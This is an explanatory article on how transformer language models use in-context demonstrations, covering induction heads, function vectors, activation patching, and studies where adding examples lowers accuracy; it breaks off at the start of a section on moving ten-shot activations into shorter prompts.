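# What changes inside a language model as in-context examples accumulate, and why more examples can hurt

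## How a language model uses examples in its prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Engineers ordinarily teach it a new task by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. With in-context learning, the user instead places a few worked examples of the task in the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model continues in the same way without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, compares the model's performance with no examples, with one, and with as many as the prompt can hold, typically 10 to 100. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

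More examples usually help, but on some tasks accuracy falls as they accumulate, occasionally below the model's accuracy with no examples. To explain why, we need to know what the examples do inside the network.

### A three-shot prompt

Here is a prompt for a very simple task, with notes on the right that are not part of it:

```
France → Paris      demonstration 1
Japan → Tokyo       demonstration 2
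Egypt → Cairo       demonstration 3
Peru →              test question
```

A demonstration is an example input paired with its output. The test question is the input the model must answer, here with "Lima". (Many papers call it the query, which is easy to confuse with the query vector in attention.) The shot count is the number of demonstrations, so this is a three-shot prompt, and the last line alone would be a zero-shot prompt.

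The prompt contains no instruction, so without examples, "Peru →" could be followed by a language or a currency as easily as by a capital. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested models on 18 simple tasks in this arrow format, including country to capital. Without examples, average accuracy was only 10 to 20 percent.

### From the prompt to the prediction

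These models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each country, capital, arrow and line break is one token, the prompt has 14 tokens, and the last is the arrow after "Peru". The model looks up a vector for each token. That vector is the start of the position's residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

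Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer puts there remains available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

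$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Adding up all $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}\Big)$$

so the final vector is literally a sum of the token's starting vector and one contribution from each component. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that turns up in many of these experiments, has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 head outputs in the sum. Many models also normalize the stream before a layer reads it, a step that *Weight Patching* (2026) writes into the formula, but the outputs still add.

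An attention head copies information between positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, using three weight matrices. The query at one position and the keys at all the others determine where information comes from, and the values determine what information it is. With the vectors for all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

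$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

and a fourth weight matrix turns the result into the $a_{\ell j}$ of the sum above. Each entry of $QK^\top$ is a score for how well one query matches one key. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, keeps those scores moderate; without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, large scores can push nearly all the weight onto a single token early in training. The mask $M$ is zero for the present and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, so no position ever receives information from further along in the text.

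The softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. At the last arrow of the Peru prompt, each head uses 14 weights to mix 14 value vectors. Because the total is fixed, adding a token to the prompt reduces the weights of the others if their scores stay the same.

The MLP works on each position separately, so "Tokyo" can affect the last arrow only through the heads. This is why Todd and colleagues searched only the heads for the effect of demonstrations. The vector at the last arrow starts out as the vector for an arrow. For the model to produce "Lima", heads have to bring in the country from one token back and the relation between countries and capitals, using the evidence in the three lines above.

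After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at that position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### What can change when the weights cannot

The matrices above are the same whether the prompt contains three examples or three hundred. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense, since its parameters stay frozen. The prompt changes only the activations, meaning every vector and attention weight the model computes to produce its answer.

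Inserting "Kenya → Nairobi" between the Egypt line and the Peru line doesn't change the activations at the first three demonstrations, because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Only the activations from the new line onwards, including those at the test question, are new.

When a paper reports that a component "changes" as examples accumulate, it could mean a change in the component's output vector, in its attention pattern (the set of softmax weights), or in its causal effect on the answer, which is how much altering the component moves the probability of "Lima". These don't have to change together. Elhage and colleagues observed that attention heads often put their weight on a token with a small value vector when they find no match. Moving weight between two such tokens changes the attention pattern but barely changes the output. An output can also grow without any later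 layer using it.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists some possible changes as the number of examples in the prompt rises. New attention heads might join the computation, whole stages might switch on abruptly, or heads that matter with few examples might stop mattering. These are claims about causal effects, so a map of attention weights cannot confirm them or rule them out.

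### Induction heads and function vectors

Elhage and colleagues found the first worked-out mechanism for in-context learning in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. These models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promoting what followed. Suppose token A is followed by B, and A later occurs again. A head in the first layer copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from that copied information, so its query at the second A matches the position of B, and the head raises B's logit.

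*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior, so that the definition also applies to large models, where nobody could trace the weights in this way. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. The tokens are random so that the model can't use what it has learned about language to predict them.

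In the Peru prompt, exact matching at the last arrow finds the three earlier arrows, which are followed by Paris, Tokyo and Cairo. Copying any of these gives a capital city, but the wrong one. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that the same heads in larger models also match text that is similar rather than identical, and that this might account for most in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" drew on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments in which the researchers disabled an attention head. In-context learning appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just when induction heads formed. The researchers rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than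 the 50th, which is broader than accuracy on a task with demonstrations.

The other idea is that the model compresses the demonstrations into a vector that represents the task. Two groups proposed this independently in 2023. Hendel and colleagues ran a model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy test question and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a real test question with no demonstrations and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The model kept around 80 to 90 percent of its ordinary few-shot accuracy. In another test, the prompt contained demonstrations of the past tense, but the vector came from a task that asks for the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time.

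Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry this information. They shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations (France → Cairo, Japan → Paris), so that the prompt no longer showed the task. Then they replaced the output of a single head with its average output $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ over intact prompts for task $t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ recovered:

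$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaged over many tasks, the effect was concentrated in a few heads. For GPT-J they kept the top ten of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs at the last position,

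$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

with $\mathcal A$ the chosen heads. Adding it to the residual stream of a zero-shot prompt, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters it went from 8.2 to 83.8. These figures cover only test questions that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they are best read as the share of few-shot performance that the vector recovers.

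Hendel and colleagues called their version a task vector, and the literature often treats it as the same thing as a function vector. The two are similar, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) correctly distinguishes them. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, while a function vector contains only what selected heads add there. Neither 2023 paper explains how several demonstrations become one vector, though *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

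In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether few-shot answers depend on induction heads or on the heads behind function vectors. They used 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with ten demonstrations per prompt. The two sets of heads hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, which earlier experiments had not controlled for. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, so much of the apparent contradiction comes from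 two meanings of "in-context learning". Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training.

### Tools for looking inside

Some of the methods behind these findings only observe the network. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property, such as whether a prompt is about capitals or currencies. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92 percent accuracy, which does not show that layer 12 computes sentiment.

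The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. It shows which tokens the model would favor if, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) puts it, computation paused there. Logit attribution applies the same matrix to a single component's output. Since the final vector is a sum, each head's direct contribution to the logit of token $k$ is $W_U[k]\cdot a_{\ell j}$, the formula in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), though this is approximate because of the normalization before the last step. The method misses any effect the head has through later layers.

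Decoding a function vector into vocabulary can fail to show what the vector does. When Todd and colleagues decoded their English-to-French vector, the top tokens were nonsense, yet adding the vector to zero-shot prompts produced correct translations 45 percent of the time. They also built a vector that matched the top 100 decoded tokens of the capitalization vector almost perfectly, but it scored 6 percent, compared with 70 percent for the original.

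To show that part of a model affects its answer, a researcher has to change that part and see how the answer changes. Ablation removes a component's output or blocks part of its attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes replacing the output with zeros from replacing it with its average over a dataset. The average is usually safer, since a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Ablation can still understate a head's importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which are mostly idle until another head fails and then partly compensate for it, by about 70 percent in one measurement.

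Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. Todd and colleagues use a variant that patches in an average activation instead of one from a single run. To study the effect of adding demonstrations, the two prompts can contain the same test question after different numbers of them. If the model answers correctly with 10 demonstrations and wrongly with 50, the researcher can patch an attention head's output from the 10-shot run into the 50-shot run and check whether the model then answers correctly.

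The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Moving activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit. If the answer requires two heads together, restoring only one does not recover it, but breaking either one ruins it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one does no harm. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter. A patch that restores the answer shows that the patched component can do so on the prompts tested, but Joshi and colleagues stress that patching a different component might have worked just as well.

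## When more examples lower accuracy

A model's accuracy with $k$ demonstrations, $A(k)$, can fall in two ways as $k$ grows. In a loss below zero-shot, $A(k) < A(0)$, so the user would have done better without the examples. In a decline past the peak, accuracy rises to a maximum at some shot count $k^*$ and then falls, though it may still be well above $A(0)$.

A loss below zero-shot accuracy and a decline past the peak may have different causes. A single demonstration can cause the loss below zero-shot, even if it is short and hardly lengthens the prompt. A decline past the peak begins after examples have already helped, so either something goes wrong as more are added or the later examples are worse than the earlier ones. Whether accuracy falls below zero-shot also depends on how good the zero-shot prompt is. If that prompt is bad, $A(0)$ is low and almost any demonstration looks useful.

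### Worse than no examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) reported an early case in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, where two GPT-3 models translated French into English. The prompt was just "French:" and the phrase, then "English:" on the next line. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The smaller model scored 23.5 with no examples, 18.0 with one and 24.1 with ten. The larger model scored 33.3, 27.6 and 33.4. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the models carried meaning from the example into the translation, as if both phrases belonged to one story.

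With the prompt format of the original GPT-3 paper, though, one example raised the same two models' scores from 15.9 to 21.8 and from 18.7 to 24.1. Zero-shot scores were much lower with that format, so there was more room to improve.

The more recent *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) covers several shot counts and both kinds of harm. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. They scored the answers with macro-averaged F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four classes with equal weight. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of articles the model puts in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's articles that the model finds).

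| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

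Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B do best with no examples. Llama 3.1 8B improves greatly with one example but loses nearly all of that gain with eight. The improvements for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are too small to be statistically significant with 200 articles.

The accuracy curve for Llama 3.3 70B is U-shaped. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that one or two examples cause the model to deliberate about them, which makes its answers longer and less accurate, and that further examples return it to the short format. They did not examine the model's internals. They also call the pattern new, although accuracy for both GPT-3 models had dipped at one example and recovered by ten. Another possible explanation is that a prompt with fewer than four examples cannot show all four labels, and the 70B model scores higher with five and eight examples than with one, two or three. That would not explain Llama 4 Scout,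 which does as badly with eight examples as with one.

Models that reason at length before answering can lose accuracy this way too. Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, invented an arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 * 4 equals 20. On the easiest of their five problem sets, DeepSeek's reasoning model got 95.5 percent right with no examples and 80.5 percent with ten random ones. With ten examples chosen from problems the model had previously got wrong, it got 94 to 96 percent. These are single runs on 200 problems, but the gap of about 15 points between the two kinds of ten-example prompt is large enough to take seriously.

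### Past the peak

The term "over-prompting" comes from *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025). They had seven models classify software requirements as functional (what the system must do) or non-functional (such as how secure or fast it must be), with 0 to 160 examples. On the larger of two datasets (6,118 labeled sentences), GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at around 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B declined from the start.

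When sorting requirements into 12 classes, both Llama models and Gemma got much worse as examples were added, but neither GPT model dropped much, and DeepSeek-V3 improved between 120 and 160 examples. GPT-4o therefore shows over-prompting on another task but hardly any on this one. Tang and colleagues then relabeled this dataset to match the current industry standard, and every model peaked with fewer examples. They guess that the new labels agree better with what the models learned in training, which would leave less for the examples to add.

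These curves confound the number of examples with their relevance. For each test sentence, Tang and colleagues picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it. The prompt with 5 examples has the five best matches, while the prompt with 160 also has many poor ones, so average relevance falls as the shot count rises.

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, come closer to separating them. Their main task was Banking77, in which a model assigns messages from bank customers to 77 intents, such as a lost card or a failed top-up. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 5,390 examples, 70 times the number of intents, which filled its context window of 128,000 tokens. With random examples, accuracy leveled off and was 82.3 percent with the longest prompt. When they instead chose the examples from each intent that were most similar to the test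 message, accuracy fell from 83.4 percent with one example per intent to 67.4 percent with 70. Both of the longest prompts had 5,390 examples from the same dataset, so the 15-point gap between them must come from which examples they contain or how they are arranged.

The same researchers found that Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy at the largest shot count, while the 8B model did not. They attribute this to "over-conditioning", but the term describes the effect more than it explains it.

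Except for the arithmetic ones, all of these demonstrations pair an input with a bare answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with up to 128 demonstrations that include a worked solution, known as a chain of thought. They compared ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning models, which write out a thinking segment before they answer. On classification without worked solutions, the ordinary models improved steadily with more examples. On mathematics with worked solutions, their accuracy was erratic and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving.

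Chung and colleagues infer that reasoning models learn procedures from the examples, while other models mostly match surface patterns. To test this, they turned off the thinking segment of Qwen3-14B in 128-shot prompts, and its accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1 to 65.8 percent. But thinking would probably help with geometry at any shot count. To show that thinking changes how the model uses additional examples, they would also need to run the comparison with few examples.

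Their own appendix also has a reasoning model that declines. Qwen3-8B solved number theory problems after demonstrations whose solutions came either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from Qwen3-8B itself. The figures are mean accuracy over five orderings, in percent:

| Who wrote the solutions | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |

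The stronger model's solutions work better in the prompt than the model's own up to 32 examples, but much worse at 128. Chung and colleagues think that a model follows solutions in its own style more easily. That does not explain why the stronger model's solutions work better when there are fewer examples, and the two sets may also differ in length.

### Where accuracy keeps rising or levels off

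The best evidence against a general decline comes from *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025). They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets with up to 2,000 examples, averaging over ten random shuffles. They used constrained decoding to limit the models to valid labels, so an unreadable answer couldn't count as an error. A long-context version of Llama 2 gained 36.8 points on average as the number of examples rose from 10 to 1,000. With randomly chosen examples, no model scored more than 2.3 points lower with its longest prompt than with its best number of examples.

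These datasets have 6 to 151 labels, and those with more labels generally needed more examples before accuracy leveled off, probably because it may take hundreds of examples to cover every label. Dwivedi and Soni's news task has four labels, all named in the instruction, so the examples added much less information.

Bertsch and colleagues also left out tasks on which others had found that long prompts don't reliably help. They excluded these tasks because models scored near zero on some and were already getting worse between 1 and 10 examples on others. But these tasks are among the most likely to show a decline, so we can't use the remaining curves to estimate how common declines are.

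Results on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro are similarly mixed. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports consistent gains on all but one dataset, where scores fluctuated and peaked at 40 examples. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), accuracy rose steadily with more examples on a dialogue task but did not improve on two tasks that needed more reasoning.

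### How much of the decline is an artifact?

Some reported degradation is only a failure to extract the model's answer. Dwivedi and Soni first scored Llama 3.3 70B with a parser (a short program that extracts the label from the model's output) that found no label in 76 percent of the five-shot answers. The measured F1 fell from 0.796 at zero-shot to 0.256 at five shots. With a corrected parser, it fell from 0.907 to 0.785. The drop shrank from 0.54 to 0.12, so the parser caused more than three quarters of the apparent degradation.

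Dwivedi and Soni treat the remaining errors as genuine misclassification, but the corrected parser can still misread answers. It accepts the first label word it finds, in upper or lower case, so an answer that mentions "world markets" before giving the label Business counts as World. They also limited answers to 20 tokens. In their example of a verbose answer, 19 words and some punctuation come before the label, so the limit would have cut off the label.

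The original parser, as printed, doesn't explain the published failure rates either. It searches the whole answer for each label, so it would have read that example correctly. The only answers that the new parser can read and the old one can't are variants such as "Science & Technology", and those can't make up three quarters of the output of a model that scores 0.785 on four classes. Some other rule, perhaps an exact match, must have produced the published rates. Parsing could still plausibly have exaggerated the loss, but the true depth of the U is uncertain.

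Adding examples can make unreadable output rarer or more common. When Bertsch and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B without constrained decoding, invalid labels became rarer as examples accumulated, even after accuracy had stopped rising. Bad formatting lowers those models' scores at small shot counts, which makes additional examples look more helpful than they are. The opposite happened with Tang and colleagues' smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which often assigned several classes to one requirement and scored markedly worse beyond 80 examples.

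Sampling noise can explain the small declines but not all the large ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Upasani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored 48.0 percent with no examples, 51.9 with four and 48.8 with 32. Even if they used all 448 questions of the main set, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this rise and fall could easily be chance. On the news articles, the same model's 95 percent intervals are 0.864 to 0.945 with no examples and 0.574 to 0.694 with two, so luck in the choice of articles doesn't explain the drop. But Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples at each shot count, sorted by class, and the intervals don't reflect how the scores would change with another set.

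Chung and colleagues' repeated trials show how much the order of examples can matter. With worked solutions from the dataset, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22.2 percent on geometry at 32 shots, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across five orderings, and 32.8 percent at 90 shots. A researcher who tried only one ordering at each shot count could have found a rise or a fall. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 59.0 to 57.4 percent over the same range, which is about one standard deviation. Ordering is less likely to explain Qwen3-8B's drop from 89.6 to 81.2 percent, which is more than four times the larger of its two standard deviations.

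The largest measured effect of example order comes from grouping examples by label. Bertsch and colleagues found that sorting the demonstrations this way lowered accuracy by 25.7 points at 1,169 shots. With few examples, sorting made almost no difference because hardly any labels were repeated. A researcher who built longer prompts class by class would therefore see a drop in accuracy that looks like harm from adding examples. This may have contributed to the drop on Banking77, if picking neighbors intent by intent left them in that order.

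The order of examples in a classification prompt matters less as their number grows. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, randomly reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reordering 10. But when the examples were worked solutions, Chung and colleagues found that results varied more between orderings as examples were added.

The deflationary reading explains much of the evidence, since classification accuracy mostly levels off when the examples and their order are random and the scoring method can parse every answer. But Qwen3-8B's decline on number theory remains after averaging over orderings, and the Banking77 decline is too large to be ordinary noise. Both declines shrink or disappear when other examples replace the original ones at the same shot count, so the number of examples can't be the whole cause. To test whether length alone lowers accuracy, researchers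 have padded prompts with uninformative text.

### Better predictions, worse answers

The most puzzling result concerns MATH, a collection of competition problems. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found that the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell beyond roughly 125 demonstrations, while its loss on the answer text kept improving. For a reference solution with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, that loss is

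$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

so a lower value means that the model gives the correct solution a higher probability. By this measure the extra examples were still helping.

Loss can improve without accuracy improving because the two measure different things. Loss measures how well the model predicts each token of the correct solution, given the correct tokens before it. Accuracy measures how often the model reaches the right final answer when it writes its own solution. Most tokens in a solution are wording and notation, which the model can learn to predict from more examples without getting better at mathematics.

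Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which ten decide whether it is right. Additional examples lower the loss on each of the other 190 tokens by 0.01, a total of 1.9. They also raise the loss on each decisive token from 0.02 to 0.05, a total of 0.3. The loss on the whole solution improves. But the probability of getting all ten decisive tokens right, as long as everything before each of them is correct, falls from $e^{-0.2}$ to $e^{-0.5}$, or from 82 to 61 percent. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

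This rules out two simple explanations. If a long prompt made all the model's predictions worse, the loss would have risen too. If every example gave the model a clearer idea of the task, and a clearer idea always led to better answers, accuracy would have kept rising. The harm must be selective. It could affect only a few decisive steps, or appear only when the model builds on its own text and carries an early mistake forward. Prompt length could still be the cause if it acts in one of these ways.

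The improving loss is less surprising than the falling accuracy. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. If the statistics of a text stay the same along its length, then the uncertainty about the next token, $h_\ell$, can't increase with more context:

$$h_{\ell+1} \le h_\ell$$

A model trained well on such text should therefore predict tokens better on average as the prompt grows, but a correct answer may depend on a few unusual tokens.

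Many researchers still prefer loss as a measure. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) relies mainly on loss because benchmark scores can shift with details of formatting and scoring, and it cites evidence that loss tracks what models can do. This is a reasonable response to the parsing problems described above, but on MATH, a researcher who looked only at loss would have missed the decline in accuracy completely.

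*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports an attempt to follow Agarwal and colleagues' set-up. The MATH dataset was unavailable for copyright reasons, so the experiment used a 500-problem subset, with 400 problems as demonstrations and 100 for testing. Many-shot prompts did not improve accuracy on this subset, on grade-school mathematics or on GPQA. With 100 test problems, the MATH experiment could have detected only a large change.

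The mismatch between loss and accuracy also complicates the search for the cause inside the model. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head from a 100-shot run into a 500-shot run and measures the loss on the reference solution. The 500-shot run may already have the lower loss, even though it gives more wrong answers, so a patch that corrects the answers could raise the loss and look harmful. The researcher has to measure the patch's effect on the decisive tokens or the final answer instead.

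## The account in which examples strengthen a circuit already present

Perhaps the model already has the attention heads it needs for a task, and each further demonstration only strengthens their contribution to the right answer. Melissa Wessel tested this in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a 2026 workshop paper that follows one circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation) through prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 10 demonstrations. The alternatives are that new heads join the circuit, whole stages become active, or early heads drop out.

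### A rule about random tokens

The task is to complete a three-token pattern:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac        demonstration 1
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest       demonstration 2
ks ^ ixe ^               test question
```

The answer is "ks", because both demonstrations follow the ABA rule, in which the third token repeats the first. Under the other rule, ABB, the third token repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so nothing the model learned about words in training can help it predict the answer.

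*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama 3.1 70B solves this task and found three stages. In the early layers, symbolic abstraction heads at the last token of each demonstration attend to the earlier copy of that token and record its place in the pattern, which marks the final "iac" as an A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to these marked tokens and predict that another A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token in the A place of the test question and copy it, which gives "ks".

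When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads of any one stage, starting with the most influential, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only once almost every head was disabled. The symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, the scores for the two roles correlate at 0.86, while the correlation with ordinary induction heads is only 0.11.

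The 70B model gets 95 percent right with two demonstrations, so it is hard to observe the circuit developing as more are added. Wessel's main model, Gemma 2-2B, gets only 17 percent of ABA questions right with one demonstration, 93 percent with four and 99 percent with ten.

### Scoring and ranking the heads

To measure how much a head contributes, Wessel used the causal mediation score from the 2025 study. It comes from activation patching between two prompts with different rules but the same right answer:

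```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac        ilege ^ iac ^ iac
ks ^ ixe ^               ixe ^ ks ^
(ABA, answer: ks)        (ABB, answer: ks)
```

The researcher takes a head's output from the ABB prompt and puts it into the run on the ABA prompt. If the head only carries the token "ks", nothing changes, since that was already the answer. If it carries the rule, the model should now apply ABB to "ks ^ ixe ^" and answer "ixe". With $z$ for the logits of the ABA prompt and $z^*$ for its logits after the patch, the score is

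$$s = \big(z^*_{\text{ixe}} - z^*_{\text{ks}}\big) - \big(z_{\text{ixe}} - z_{\text{ks}}\big)$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. For symbolic abstraction heads the patch goes in at the last token of each demonstration, and for symbolic induction heads it goes in at the last position of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, the researcher keeps the rule the same and swaps the two tokens of the test question, so that a high score now means the head carries the answer token itself.

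Ranking the heads by score at each shot count shows whether the same ones stay on top. About 90 percent of heads score near zero and their order is mostly noise, so Wessel compared the rankings with rank-biased overlap, a measure that Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed to give the top of a list more weight than the bottom. If $X_d$ is the number of heads that appear in the top $d$ of both rankings, then, apart from a negligible last term,

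$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{D} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{X_d}{d}$$

where $D$ is the number of heads. With $p = 0.9$, the top ten ranks carry about 86 percent of the weight. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.1.

### From one demonstration to ten

All three stages are already detectable in Gemma with one demonstration. The leading symbolic induction head, L14H0 (head 0 of layer 14, counting from zero), scores 0.9 on the ABB rule with one demonstration and 7.4 with ten. Patching this head alone therefore multiplies the odds of the other answer over the original by about 2.5 with one demonstration and about 1,600 with ten. Averaged over both rules, L14H0's score grows about sixfold, from 1.40 to 9.02, and the top retrieval head's score grows eightfold, from 0.82 to 6.73. Scores and accuracy both rise most between two and four demonstrations.

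The table compares the rankings at one shot and at ten. The number in parentheses is how many heads stay in the top five at all four shot counts, which would be close to zero by chance.

| Model | Abstraction | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.66 (3) | 0.72 (4) | 0.78 (3) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.54 (3) | 0.65 (4) | 0.76 (4) |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.29 (1) | 0.45 (1) | 0.57 (3) |

Llama behaves much like Gemma, although it starts from 60 percent accuracy on ABA. Qwen is noisier. Wessel attributes this to reshuffling among the leading heads, since the top-ten lists are more stable than the top-five lists. But only four of Qwen's top ten symbolic induction heads stay in the top ten throughout, and the score of its strongest, L20H26, rises from 2.20 to 3.51 at two shots and then falls to 1.67 at ten. The top five scores add up to 4.3 at one shot, 6.6 at two and 5.1 at ten. These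 scores are more consistent with symbolic induction in Qwen spreading over more heads than with the same heads getting stronger.

The scores also come only from prompts that the model answered correctly. With one demonstration, Gemma fails on most ABA prompts, so the early rankings cover only the minority of prompts on which the circuit worked. This probably makes the circuit look more stable than it is.

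A score in logits could also grow because the model becomes more confident overall. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) addresses this by dividing each head's effect by the original gap between the two answers. The task was two-step recall, such as going from Oshawa to Canada to Ottawa, with only the city and the capital in the prompt. In Gemma 2 27B, the heads that identify the country still became more influential as demonstrations accumulated.

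### Moving ten-shot activations into shorter prompts

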